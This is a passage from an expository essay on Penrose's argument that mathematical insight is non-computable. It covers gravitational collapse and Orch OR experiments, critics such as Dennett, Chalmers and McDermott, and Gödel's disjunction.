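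Nobody could use this to solve the halting problem. To make the first hundred ripples, a builder would need to know which hundred programs halt first, and the wave would then add a hundred numbers that she could have added on paper. To learn from the wave whether program 10 halts, she would have to include enough ripples, and no algorithm can tell her how many are enough. If the unit of length is a metre, the 36th ripple has a wavelength smaller than an atom, and at that scale the equation no longer describes a real medium.

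The construction also depends on a profile that is not smooth. It has a slope everywhere, but there is no limit on how sharply the slope changes. With such a limit, we would know how close together to take two heights to estimate the slope, and the slope would be computable. Penrose therefore doubts that Pour-El and Richards's result has any physical importance. Copeland and colleagues say it is an open question whether the necessary starting data can occur in nature.

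### Why quantum computers and chance are not enough

A quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem, because an ordinary computer can simulate it. A list of 2^*n* complex numbers describes the state of *n* quantum bits, and each step of a quantum computation replaces these numbers with weighted sums of them. An ordinary computer can do the same arithmetic to any required accuracy and work out the probability of each final result. For 300 quantum bits the list would be longer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the simulation is impossible in practice, but it is still an algorithm. Penrose accepts this, citing an analysis by the physicist David Deutsch, and does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer in the usual sense.

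An ordinary computer cannot reproduce the particular outcome of a quantum measurement if that outcome is really random. An endless series of random coin tosses is almost certain to be non-computable in the strict sense, but it would not help a mathematician. Suppose a coin-tossing machine could answer every question about whether a program halts, with a two-thirds chance of being right each time. A program without a coin could work through every possible sequence of tosses, adding up the probabilities of those that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", until one total exceeded a half. It would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

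Penrose says that random choices are not "usefully" non-algorithmic, and that programs imitate them well enough with pseudo-random numbers. He takes the same view of chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. They are hard to predict in practice but would normally be computable from exact starting data. He needs a law that determines events in a way no computer could follow, and that a brain could use to judge what is true.

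### Penrose's proposal about gravity

Penrose looks for this law in a gap in quantum mechanics. Between measurements, a quantum state changes smoothly and deterministically, and a particle can be in a superposition of two places at once. In standard theory, measuring the particle's position replaces the superposition with one of the two places, with a definite probability for each. Physicists call this change the collapse of the quantum state, and they disagree about what happens when it occurs. Penrose thinks collapse is a real physical event that happens with or without an observer.

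He suggests that gravity causes it. According to general relativity, a mass curves the spacetime around it, so a mass in a superposition of two places also puts spacetime into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose thinks that this is unstable, and the greater the difference, the sooner it collapses. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) gives the approximate time as

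τ ≈ ħ / (GM²/Δr),

where *M* is the mass, Δr is the distance between the two places, G is the gravitational constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For two places a hundredth of a millimetre apart, a single proton would stay in superposition for more than 10^17 years, but a speck of dust weighing a billionth of a gram would collapse in about sixteen microseconds. The proposal would therefore explain why we see quantum effects in particles and not in furniture.

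In 1990 Penrose suggested that quantum collapse might play a role in the growth and shrinkage of dendritic spines, small projections on neurons that affect the strength of their connections. Many patterns of growth might exist in superposition until collapse reduced them to one. He also thought the brain was too hot to preserve quantum states for long, and said his argument did not depend on the idea about spines.

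He later joined the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, who proposed a different site, the microtubules. These hollow tubes inside cells are made of the protein tubulin and help cells keep their shape. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction ("Orch OR"), quantum states develop in microtubules and then collapse by Penrose's mechanism, and these events produce consciousness. A common objection is that a warm, noisy brain would destroy such states too quickly. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) notes that Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated how long the states would last, allowing for shielding and for the electrical properties of the surroundings.

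*Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) summarises Orch OR as claiming that microtubules can operate on information in a "non-computational way". Nothing described so far explains how. The formula for τ estimates when a superposition will collapse but does not determine which alternative will result. Penrose needs a non-computable rule to select the alternative, and he leaves that rule to a future theory of physics that he describes as "presently unknown in detail".

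### Testing whether gravity causes collapse

The physicist Lajos Diósi had also proposed that gravity causes collapse, and experimenters usually test what they call the Diósi-Penrose model. In the model's standard form, random collapses keep giving particles small jolts. *Nuclear Physics Mid Term Plan at LNGS* (2025), a research plan for Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, explains that these jolts should make charged particles emit radiation. The amount depends on R₀, the distance over which the model spreads out each particle's mass. Penrose suggested that R₀ should be about the size of the wave function of an atomic nucleus, which leaves no free parameter.

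Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for this radiation in 2021. They collected data for about two months with a germanium detector deep underground at Gran Sasso, where the rock blocks most cosmic rays. In the energy range they studied, they counted 576 photons, compared with about 506 expected from known sources of radioactivity. The model with Penrose's value of R₀ predicts a much larger difference. That value is about 0.05 × 10^−10 metres for the nuclei in the detector, but the results required R₀ to be at least 0.54 × 10^−10 metres, more than ten times as large.

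*Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* accepts that the missing radiation rules out the version without a free parameter, but points out that this applies only to models in which random noise drives collapse. It presents another gravitational model, which predicts no such radiation but might require interferometry with masses approaching the Planck mass, about a fiftieth of a milligram, to test. Physicists have since looked for radiation from collapse with the Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, and with XENONnT, a dark matter detector. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, shows that physicists are still discussing what the 2021 result means.

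The result counts against only one precise version of gravitational collapse. It leaves open whether collapse is computable, because outcomes in the tested model are random. Even if a later experiment detected collapse, supporting Penrose's proposal would also require showing that the outcomes followed a non-computable rule and were not random.

### Testing quantum effects in microtubules

Orch OR holds that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules should make anaesthetics act more slowly. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on male rats. They injected the rats with either 0.75 milligrams per kilogram of the stabilising drug epothilone B or the same liquid without the drug. They then gave the rats 4% isoflurane,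 an anaesthetic gas, and timed how long the rats took to lose the reflex of turning themselves upright. With the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer, a large effect at 1.9 standard deviations. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, says that a later study broadly replicated the effect using other drugs that act on microtubules.

These findings are reasonable evidence that microtubules affect how anaesthetics work. They are much weaker evidence for quantum processes. Neurons also use microtubules to transport materials, so a drug that changes the structure of microtubules could alter the response to an anaesthetic through ordinary chemistry.

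Laboratory measurements give more direct evidence about the physics inside microtubules. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment on how far energy travels between molecules of tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin. The average distance was 6.6 nanometres without an anaesthetic, 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Anaesthetics therefore appear to interfere with energy transfer, but even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of a single tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres, and Orch OR needs quantum states on a far larger scale.

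*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* argues that the indirect evidence now justifies trying to measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly. It proposes testing whether clinical doses of anaesthetics reversibly weaken the cooperative light emission observed in tryptophan networks, an effect that should grow with the dose. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, the effect should also be greater for more potent anaesthetics, but so far only computer modelling has shown this pattern. Michael Wiest, who also took part in the rat study, is more optimistic. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), he cites evidence of a large-scale entangled quantum state in the living human brain that varies with consciousness and with performance on memory tasks.

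Energy transfer and entanglement are part of standard quantum mechanics, and a computer can in principle calculate how they develop. Quantum effects like these in the brain would make Orch OR more plausible as biology, but they would not be evidence of a non-computable process. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a classification of objections to digital consciousness, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) also list the claim that consciousness needs a non-computable ability separately from the claim that it depends on quantum properties, although Penrose makes both.

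### From electrons to judgements

Even a non-computable law of collapse might make no difference to thought. In his 1990 commentary on Penrose, Chalmers observed that neurons might behave algorithmically even if electrons did not. The equations of Doyle's flip-flop, the one-bit circuit, are probably uncomputable, but engineers design it so that small variations in voltage do not change whether it stores a 0 or a 1. The computer's calculations depend only on the stored bit. A neuron similarly either fires or does not. If its firing is not sensitive to the non-computable details of collapse, a program could ignore those details and still reproduce the mathematician's judgements.

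Penrose's suggestion about dendritic spines was partly an attempt to close this gap. If collapse determines which connections grow stronger, it could influence which neurons fire. But the non-computable part of the process would also have to affect the judgements in a way that made them more reliable, rather than just adding something like noise. Penrose has not described a mechanism that would do this.

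Penrose can answer that his argument starts from thought rather than from electrons. He believes Gödel's theorem shows that mathematical judgement is non-computable, and he infers that some mechanism in the brain must let non-computable physics affect it. If the Gödel argument is right, the inference is sound for a materialist, even though nobody yet knows the mechanism. But the physics then gives no independent support to the claim about judgement. Chalmers later made this point more sharply, saying that readers who reject the Gödel argument have little reason to accept that physics is non-computable.

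Penrose also holds that collapse occurs throughout nature, with or without consciousness. In his reply to the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, he accepted that important non-algorithmic processes should therefore occur below the level of consciousness. He is thus not proposing a special law for minds, but he must still explain why collapse leads to understanding in a brain and not in a stone. He said only that consciousness must have some special role, and that understanding it would take more than a theory of quantum gravity.

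### Contact with a Platonic world

In 1990 Penrose suggested that consciousness involves "some kind of contact with the timeless Platonic world", and that mathematicians communicate properly only when each makes this contact. Several commentators thought this account of mathematical insight brought back something like the mystery he wanted to avoid.

Franklin Boyle said that Penrose had replaced one form of dualism with another. Supporters of strong AI have to explain how an abstract algorithm is related to physical matter, and Penrose has to explain the same thing about a non-algorithmic grasp of abstract truths. Boyle complained that Penrose offered no principled connection between physical laws and mental behaviour, only analogies.

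The psychologist Alan Garnham asked what the Platonic world was supposed to explain. Penrose uses it to account for the agreement among mathematicians, but it could do so only if it guided them all in the same way. We would then need to explain why they interpret the Platonic world alike, which is more obscure than why they agree about proofs. Garnham thought that training and shared practice accounted for most of their agreement.

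James Higginbotham accepted that a philosophy of mathematics must account for the experience of discovery, but questioned how much we can learn from that experience about what is discovered. He also pointed out that Platonism would not establish Penrose's conclusion. Even if mathematical truths exist independently of us, it doesn't follow that we can know any that lie beyond every consistent formal system.

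Penrose replied that most mathematicians are Platonists to some degree and that the alternatives have worse problems. He thought Garnham had not explained how mathematicians settle questions by abstract reasoning and agree so closely on the answers. He saw no conflict between Platonism and science, and added that if Platonism was mysticism, it was the only kind he could accept. He also argued that supporters of strong AI were as guilty of dualism as he was. They say that the material running an algorithm makes no difference to the mind it produces, so he asked why they needed any material at all, and whether tracing the printed steps with a finger would be enough.

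This is a fair challenge to strong AI, but it does not answer Garnham. Penrose needs a physical account of how contact with the Platonic world changes what happens in a brain, because contact that changed nothing there could not explain why mathematicians agree. A materialist would do better to leave this contact out, since neither Penrose's argument from Gödel nor his physics depends on it.

### Is there a physical law that would satisfy the argument?

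Copeland and colleagues think the main difficulty for Penrose is that his argument proves too much. In 1939 Turing described oracle machines, which are Turing machines with an extra operation that no ordinary Turing machine can carry out. For example, the oracle might determine whether any ordinary program halts. If non-computable physics gave the brain this oracle, we could number all the programs that use it and repeat Penrose's diagonal argument for them. Anyone who knew that an oracle procedure was sound would also know of an endless computation that the procedure missed. The argument would therefore show that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound oracle procedure, just as it shows that they do not use a knowably sound algorithm. A more powerful oracle would lead to the same result.

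Penrose noticed this problem in *Shadows of the Mind* and answered that human understanding need not be as powerful as an oracle for the halting problem, and that physics need only supply something not equivalent to any specific oracle machine. Copeland and colleagues reply that some oracles are weaker than the halting oracle but still go beyond Turing machines, and that the argument rules these out too.

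The regress requires a further assumption. The computation that the procedure misses now consults the oracle, so mathematicians must be able to reason reliably about the oracle's answers as well as about ordinary programs. Penrose could deny that they can. Otherwise he must say that mathematicians use a sound procedure, fixed by an exact physical law, whose soundness they cannot know. Chalmers says the same of an algorithm on behalf of computationalism, and Penrose finds that implausible. Lucas and Gödel were willing to take the argument beyond physics. Lucas concluded that no scientific enquiry could exhaust the human mind, and Gödel described the brain as a computing machine "connected with a spirit". Penrose wants to stop at physics, but he has not shown how his argument allows him to.

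The problem is Penrose's argument for non-computable physics, not the idea itself. A materialist can consistently believe that an exact law governs the brain, that no computer can simulate its effects, and that mathematical judgement depends on those effects. None of this requires a soul or contact with a Platonic world. But Copeland and colleagues, who take the hypothesis seriously, say there is "not a shred" of empirical evidence for it. The experiments on collapse and microtubules do not change that, so for now the case for non-computable physics in the brain depends on the argument from Gödel's theorem.

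## Mathematical insight as the work of fallible algorithms

If ordinary computation can explain mathematical insight, a materialist does not need non-computable physics. Most computationalists suggest that the brain runs algorithms that usually give the right answer but are not guaranteed to, and that these algorithms produce both mathematicians' insights and their mistakes. They do not claim that the brain runs an algorithm for finding mathematical truth.

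### Winning at chess without a guarantee

In a 1990 commentary on Penrose, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that fallible algorithms could account for mathematical insight, comparing mathematicians with chess programs. Ordinary chess programs checkmate people all the time, even though searching every possible game would take far too long and there is probably no practical algorithm that guarantees checkmate. Dennett said you could safely bet your life that the best of these programs would always beat him.

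Strictly speaking, such a program runs an algorithm for playing legal chess. It typically looks a limited number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions by rough measures such as the value of the remaining pieces, and picks the move with the best score. Nobody can prove that this will beat every opponent, but we can explain why it usually wins. Dennett concluded that it is a fallacy to argue that because someone is superb at a task and no practical algorithm exists for it, no algorithm explains their success. He thought Penrose had argued this way about mathematicians. Their brains might be running an algorithm for staying alive that, by a long and indirect route, also became very good, though not perfect, at recognising friends, food, sound arguments and mathematical truths.

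The analogy is inexact, because a perfect chess algorithm exists but is too slow, whereas Turing proved that no algorithm can say of every program whether it halts. But the inference is no better for the halting problem. Suppose a program runs any given computation for a million steps and then prints "never halts" if the computation is still going. It always gives an answer, and it is wrong only about computations that stop after the millionth step. Turing's theorem implies that no such program is right every time, but it doesn't limit how often one can be right about the computations that people actually investigate. Dennett complained that Penrose had not tried to establish any such limit. He considered the limits of infallible algorithms irrelevant to biology, because animals rely on methods that sometimes fail, even when their lives are at risk.

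Penrose replied that mathematicians' insights are correct and non-algorithmic, rather than approximate and algorithmic. He said the mathematical community makes extraordinarily few mistakes, even though most of pure mathematics is remote from anything that affected our ancestors' survival. This accuracy needs explaining, and Dennett's remark about byproducts hardly explains it. Part of the explanation may be that mathematicians check one another's work. If each reader of a proof independently missed one error in ten, four readers would together miss only one in ten thousand. A community of fallible algorithms could therefore be far more reliable than any of its members.

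### Giving up a hopeless search

In the London Review of Books, Flanagan imagines a primitive program called Dopey that does whatever it is told. Asked to find an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers, Dopey searches for ever, while people can see that the search is hopeless. Flanagan says this shows only that people do not use Dopey's algorithm. A better program could try the best strategy available, detect a pattern of failure, and reach "high confidence" that there is no such number. He adds that a program could guess whether a system is consistent, based on what it had learned. The guesses would be computable even though the program had not deduced them from axioms.

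In mathematics, however, a pattern of failure can be misleading. A program that looks for a whole number *n* such that *n*² + *n* + 41 is not prime will fail with every number from 0 to 39 and then succeed with 40, which gives 41². Mathematicians have a better reason for giving up Dopey's search. They can write any two even numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, so the sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is even. Flanagan's improved program reaches the same conclusion for a different reason.

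The computer scientist Jan Zytkow, another of the 1990 commentators on Penrose, described a program that comes closer. He discussed the problem of turning one string of letters into another by applying given rules. No algorithm can always tell whether this is possible. Penrose had argued that people can do better than trying one sequence of rules after another, because they can look for a property that the first string has, that every rule preserves, and that the second string lacks. For example, if each rule adds or removes exactly two letters, no sequence of rules will turn a four-letter string into a five-letter one. Zytkow pointed out that a program can monitor its own progress, abandon an unsuccessful search and look for a proof that there is no solution. It will not always find one, but nobody has shown that people always can. (Zytkow agreed with Penrose that no computer could fully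 reproduce the mind. He just found the argument unconvincing.)

### Insight without conscious rules

Mathematicians often have no sense of following rules when they see that something is true. Chalmers, in his 1990 commentary on Penrose, said that this supports Penrose's conclusion only if we assume that no algorithm is at work below the level of consciousness. As a counterexample he cited a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solved analogy puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *ijk* change?" Many small routines grouped and compared the letters, and an answer emerged from their interaction. Every part of the program was computation, but its overall behaviour did not look algorithmic, and Chalmers thought that its "insights" were similar in kind to a mathematician's.

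That comparison overstates the ability of a program that rearranged short strings of letters. Chalmers also conceded that neural networks had not had much success with extended reasoning such as mathematics, which was true in 1990 but no longer is. His logical point requires only that a program produce some behaviour that seems free of rules, however simple that behaviour is.

Penrose regarded this as another form of Dennett's suggestion and answered both by arguing that a hidden algorithm for mathematics would be too complicated to have evolved and at odds with how mathematicians work. So he does not rely on introspection alone. McDermott, also writing in 1990, said that a computational theory of mathematics would explain what it is to "see" that an argument is correct, and would not predict that mathematicians feel like robots. He admitted that nobody had any idea what such a theory would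 look like, but he expected any program that searched for proofs to rely on many small strategies that work now and then. Such a program would be incomplete and would make mistakes, as human mathematicians do.

### Do mathematicians contradict themselves?

Mistakes matter to Penrose's argument because Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. If the system that corresponds to human reasoning is inconsistent, the theorem does not apply, and Penrose cannot use it to find a truth that the system cannot prove. Turing apparently favoured this response to arguments from Gödel's theorem. In a 1947 lecture he said that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent.

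McDermott thinks a single mistake by a mathematician is enough to show that mathematicians do not embody a sound algorithm. His main example is Alfred Kempe's purported proof, published in 1879, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The error did not come to light until Percy Heawood published it in 1890. For those eleven years, McDermott says, the mathematical community was in a state of contradiction, and he sees no reason to think any other period is different. Often nobody has the time or inclination to look for gaps in a published proof. He suspects that the claims the community endorses at any given time are inconsistent with one another.

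But an unsound system can be consistent. People can hold a false belief without contradicting themselves, and Gödel's theorem still applies to an unsound system if it is consistent. False P-sentences are the exception, since any system with enough arithmetic is inconsistent if it proves one.

Kempe's theorem was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, but his proof wrongly assumed, in an intermediate step, that a certain method of recolouring maps always works. Heawood found a map on which it fails. The claim that the method always works is a P-sentence, because a program could test it on one map after another and stop at the first failure. Mathematicians who accepted every step of Kempe's proof therefore had inconsistent beliefs without knowing it.

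### Living with a contradiction

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose someone believes both that Kempe's method always works and that it does not. The first belief implies that either the method always works or 2 = 3, since an "either-or" statement is true if one of its halves is. The second belief rules out the first half, which leaves 2 = 3. The same steps would prove any other statement, which is why Penrose says that if set theory turned out to be inconsistent, it would be no approximation to mathematics at all. However, none of Kempe's readers believed that 2 = 3.

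This is possible because people do not assert everything that follows from their beliefs, and programs need not print everything that follows from their output. McDermott describes a program that responds to any sentence P by printing "P and not-P". He then changes it so that it answers "False" to "The earth is flat" and "True" to "The earth is not flat", and treats all other sentences as before. The program now contradicts itself on almost every subject but gives correct answers about the shape of the Earth. The contradictions are only in what the printed sentences mean; the rules by which the computer operates are consistent, because they never put it in two different states at once.

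Real reasoners have better ways to limit the damage, and the simplest is to use only a few beliefs at a time. To find the slope of the curve *x*², early users of calculus divided (*x* + *h*)² − *x*² by a tiny quantity *h*, which gave 2*x* + *h*, and then dropped the *h*. The division makes sense only if *h* is not zero, but dropping *h* is strictly correct only if *h* is zero. Mathematicians got correct results this way for more than a century because they did not use both assumptions in the same step.

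A mathematician who derives 2 = 3 looks for a premise to give up. A program can do this too, if it records which assumptions each conclusion depends on and withdraws one of them when a contradiction appears. Doyle, whose objections to Penrose came up earlier, described such a program in 1979.

Another possibility is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. The philosopher Graham Priest developed one in which a sentence can be true, false or both. Suppose A is both and B is only false. Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and "not A" is true because A is also false, but B is not true. The reasoning that led from Kempe's method to 2 = 3 is therefore invalid in this logic.

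Priest has also described inconsistent versions of arithmetic. In one, all the numbers from some huge number *N* onwards count as a single number, so *N* = *N* + 1 is both true and false, while 0 = 1 is only false. Every truth of ordinary arithmetic is true in this system. The system has only finitely many numbers, so an algorithm can work out which sentences are true in it. An algorithm can therefore assert every arithmetical truth, including the Gödel sentence of every consistent system, without asserting every sentence.

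The inconsistent algorithm also asserts many falsehoods. For most hard questions about whether an equation has a solution, it gives both answers. Mathematicians usually give one answer or none, and the answer they give is usually right. Inconsistency may exempt an algorithm from Gödel's theorem, but it does not explain how mathematicians tell truths from falsehoods. The computer scientist Bruce MacLennan made a similar point in 1990, when he said that the mystery is the practical constraints that keep informal reasoning free of contradiction most of the time, not the power of that reasoning.

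### The idealised mathematician

Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians often make errors, and that even the whole community may be far from perfect. He thinks this is beside the point, because errors are correctable and his argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He says there is an impersonal standard of correctness, and that mathematicians with enough time and perseverance can normally tell whether an argument meets it. Even Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem supplied an important ingredient of the successful one. *Shadows of the Mind* therefore separates correctable errors from the conclusions that mathematicians regard as "unassailable", and applies Gödel's theorem only to the latter.

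Linguists draw a similar distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker says. People who know how to add may still get a long column of figures wrong when they are tired, but the wrong total is not evidence that their method is unsound. Chalmers has some sympathy with the idea that our mathematical competence is sound even though our performance sometimes contains errors. If that idea is right, a single mistake is not enough for McDermott's argument. It shows that mathematicians sometimes assert falsehoods, but it may come from a lapse in applying a sound method.

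Kempe's error survived in print for eleven years, so it is harder to treat as a lapse. The mathematician Edward Nelson says in *Mathematics and the Mind* that whenever mathematicians have believed they could see a truth without proof, they have been deluded. They were sure that only geometry could solve cubic equations, until del Ferro, Tartaglia and Cardano solved them by algebra. Euclid's parallel postulate also seemed plainly true until Lobachevsky and Bolyai devised geometries in which it fails. Nelson overstates his case, and neither example is much like the simple claims about computations that Penrose needs. But the examples show that a whole community can be wrong about something it finds obvious.

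McDermott asks what would mark a conclusion as unassailable. Publication in a good journal is not enough, nor is a century without correction, because some errors have lasted longer. Penrose cannot define it as provability in some formal system, because he holds that no formal system captures everything unassailable. McDermott concludes that unassailability amounts to a subjective feeling, and he does not see how it could be both informal and guaranteed to be accurate.

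Penrose answers that this conflict is what forces us to a non-computational view. If we can guarantee that a system's rules are sound, we can also guarantee that its Gödel sentence is true, even though the sentence cannot be derived from those rules. This inference is correct, but McDermott doubts that mathematicians can guarantee the soundness of all their own reasoning, and Penrose assumes that they can.

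Dennett had made a more general objection to the ideal in 1990. He said Penrose might fervently believe that an ideal mathematician would be consistent but could not prove it mathematically, because the theorems he relies on rule out such proofs. Dennett called the belief an "unlikely and unmotivated dogma" and thought there was every empirical reason to reject it. He was partly unfair, since he also attributed to Penrose the view that the ideal mathematician could intuit every mathematical truth, which Penrose denied. An unproved assumption can also be reasonable, and the errors of real mathematicians do not refute an assumption about an ideal one. But Dennett was right that the ideal mathematician's consistency is an assumption and does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

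Even if the assumption is true, a conclusion about ideal mathematicians may not apply to real ones. Penrose grants that real mathematicians might be entirely computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, and says this may seem "not unreasonable". He then asks how computational beings could approximate a non-computational ideal.

### Approaching a standard that no algorithm meets

A simple program can do so in one sense. Given any computation, it prints "never halts" and then starts running the computation. If the computation halts, the program prints a correction. Its final answer is right for every computation, and it corrects each error within a finite time. It does not solve the halting problem, because while the answer is "never halts" nobody can tell whether a correction will come. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied trial-and-error procedures of this kind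 in 1965.

An algorithm's errors can therefore all be correctable, even when we measure them against a standard that no algorithm can meet. Penrose had considered provisional answers in 1990, in reply to the computer scientist Rudi Lutz, and said that they added nothing new because the program was still an algorithm. But an ordinary algorithm whose answers eventually agree with a non-computable ideal is exactly what a computationalist wants.

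Mathematicians do more than this program, since they give proofs and often regard a question as settled. *Shadows* tries to use this against the appeal to errors. Penrose imagines a large collection of robot mathematicians, whose random errors we could remove by letting the robots vote on their most confident assertions. McDermott extracts a general argument from this idea. Suppose mathematicians have 500 years to decide whether a given program halts and another 500 years to look for errors in their answer. Perhaps no wrong answer about a program of moderate length would survive. Longer programs would need more time, but suppose some computable rule sets a sufficient deadline for each length. Let Q be an algorithm that can make mistakes at first, but whose answers are always right if they survive until the deadline.

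1. Choose a maximum length *c*. Write a program that runs Q on every problem up to that length, collects the answers that survive until the deadline, and lists everything that follows from them logically. All these statements are true.
2. Let the program take the text of another program as input, and halt if it finds on its list the statement that the other program never halts when given its own text. Call the result Q*. If Q* halts, the statement is true.
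3. The text of Q* hardly gets longer as *c* increases, because *c* appears in it only as a number, and doubling a number adds just one binary digit. We can therefore choose *c* large enough for the question "Does Q* halt when given its own text?" to be among the problems that Q works on.
4. If Q* did halt when given its own text, it would have found the true statement that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So it never halts. But then this statement is not on the list, and Q has not settled the question by the deadline.

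McDermott accepts the argument and calls it ingenious. The argument shows that a reasoner who makes mistakes is still subject to incompleteness if it corrects them all by some computable deadline. The trial-and-error program escapes incompleteness only because its corrections have no computable deadline.

McDermott, however, denies that people could settle the question that Q misses. They would need the text of Q, which would have to simulate many mathematicians and a large part of their environment. They would also need to know that no error could survive a deadline, whatever random events occurred in the simulation. He suspects that nobody could rule out such an error, for the algorithm or for human mathematicians.

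Penrose replied that McDermott had missed the essential point. He said errors could save computationalism only if a kind of "conspiracy" prevented any computational procedure from weeding them out of a finite set of assertions. But such a procedure always exists for a finite set, because a program could contain a list of the errors. The difficulty is knowing which list is correct, and people or robots could be unable to recognise a procedure that would remove all their mistakes even if there were no conspiracy.

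### If inconsistency were the only flaw

Chalmers advises defenders of AI not to rely on the claim that human reasoning is unsound, because this would concede too much to Penrose. If unsoundness were the only flaw in the argument, there would be parts of our arithmetical competence that no sound formal system could duplicate. Suppose a program reproduced a mathematician's judgements, including the errors, and we then removed the errors. If only inconsistency had protected the original program from Penrose's argument, the corrected one would also have to lack some of the mathematician's true insights, so our unsoundness would be essential to our ability to see that Gödel sentences are true.

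Chalmers finds this implausible, and ordinary examples support him. To see that the Gödel sentence of PA is true, a mathematician has to accept that PA is consistent, which ZF proves, and none of this requires a mistake. Inconsistency would not help mathematicians with their own Gödel sentence either. A system's Gödel sentence is true exactly when the system is consistent, so if the system that corresponds to their judgements is inconsistent, its Gödel sentence is false and they would be making another mistake by asserting it.

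The appeal to inconsistency succeeds against one version of Penrose's argument, which uses Gödel's theorem to infer that no program could assert what real mathematicians assert. That inference fails because the theorem applies only if their assertions are consistent. The appeal does not show that their reasoning is computable, or that an ideal mathematician would be inconsistent. A computationalist therefore needs another answer to someone who assumes that an ideal mathematician is consistent. Chalmers prefers to say that our reasoning may be a sound formal system that cannot demonstrate its own soundness, which does not require mathematicians to be wrong about anything.

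## Gödel's either-or and the case for leaving the question open

Long before Lucas or Penrose wrote about his theorem, Gödel considered the possibility that Chalmers defends, that a program matches our mathematical reasoning although we cannot show the program to be sound. He thought this highly unlikely, but he knew that his theorems did not rule it out. In a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951, he therefore claimed only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both. Philosophers now call this claim Gödel's disjunction.

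### From a matching program to an unsolvable problem

The Gödel sentences of familiar systems are not absolutely unsolvable. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also refers to arbitrary sets of numbers, can prove that PA is consistent. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on up into set theory. In *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, the philosopher Peter Koellner (2022) describes an absolutely undecidable statement as one that no justified set of axioms could settle, and says that Gödel was quick to deny that his theorems had produced one. In this debate, a statement is absolutely provable if the idealised mathematician could prove it by any means.

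To derive the disjunction, we assume that every arithmetical statement is true or false, and that the idealised mathematician proves only true ones.

1. Suppose that some program generates exactly the arithmetical statements she can prove. Let F be the corresponding formal system.
2. Everything she can prove is true, so F is sound and therefore consistent.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, F does not prove that F is consistent, although this is true.
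4. F proves everything she can prove, so she cannot prove that F is consistent either.
5. She cannot disprove it, because it is true and she proves only truths.

If a program matches her, she can never solve the problem of whether F is consistent. Gödel's other alternative is that no program matches her. Both alternatives could hold, since she might differ from every program and still be unable to solve some problems.

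According to Koellner, Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but did not think he could prove either. Gödel also held that if a program did match us, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct, and we would mistake our inability to understand our own workings for inexhaustibility. A computationalist can explain Penrose's impression that human insight always goes beyond any given set of rules in the same way.

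### Two inferences against materialism

Gödel thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. The brain appears to be a finite machine, with a finite number of neurons and connections. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, he reasoned, it cannot be reduced to the brain, and we must accept some form of vitalism, the view that living things involve more than ordinary physical processes. If instead some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, then mathematics cannot be entirely our own creation. A creator, he said, necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures, because they have only the ones he gave them. Mathematical facts would therefore have to exist independently of us, as Platonists believe.

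The computer scientist Arnon Avron (2020) objects to Gödel's inference about the brain. To get from the claim that no formal system can match the mind to the claim that the mind is not the brain, Gödel has to use Church's thesis in two different senses. The original thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. Gödel also needs the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical machine computes, including a brain. That is a claim about physics, and the evidence for the original thesis does not support it. A brain with finitely many parts might still surpass every Turing machine, because the parts might change continuously or obey a non-computable law. So a materialist who thinks that the mind surpasses every Turing machine can conclude, as Penrose does, that the brain does too.

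The inference to Platonism is also doubtful. A programmer chooses every instruction in her program, but she need not know everything that follows from them. She may, for example, have no way of finding out whether the program will ever halt. Gödel could answer that there is still a fact about whether it halts, and that this is the sort of objectivity he had in mind. But such a fact doesn't threaten materialism about minds. Someone can believe that thinking depends wholly on the brain and also that a certain program will run for ever, whether or not anyone can prove it.

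### Writing down what the idealised mathematician can do

Gödel called his disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, quotes the single sentence that Gödel offered as an argument for it. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), Koellner asks whether the disjunction deserves that description. He uses a formal system called EAT, which consists of PA with additional axioms for truth and for absolute provability. EAT makes four basic assumptions about the idealised mathematician:

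- She can prove every truth of elementary logic.
- If she can prove A and can prove "if A then B", she can prove B.
- Whatever she can prove is true.
- If she can prove A, she can prove that she can prove A.

She can also prove the axioms of EAT, including the usual rules for truth, such as that "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true. EAT applies the word "true" only to statements that do not mention truth, which keeps out paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true".

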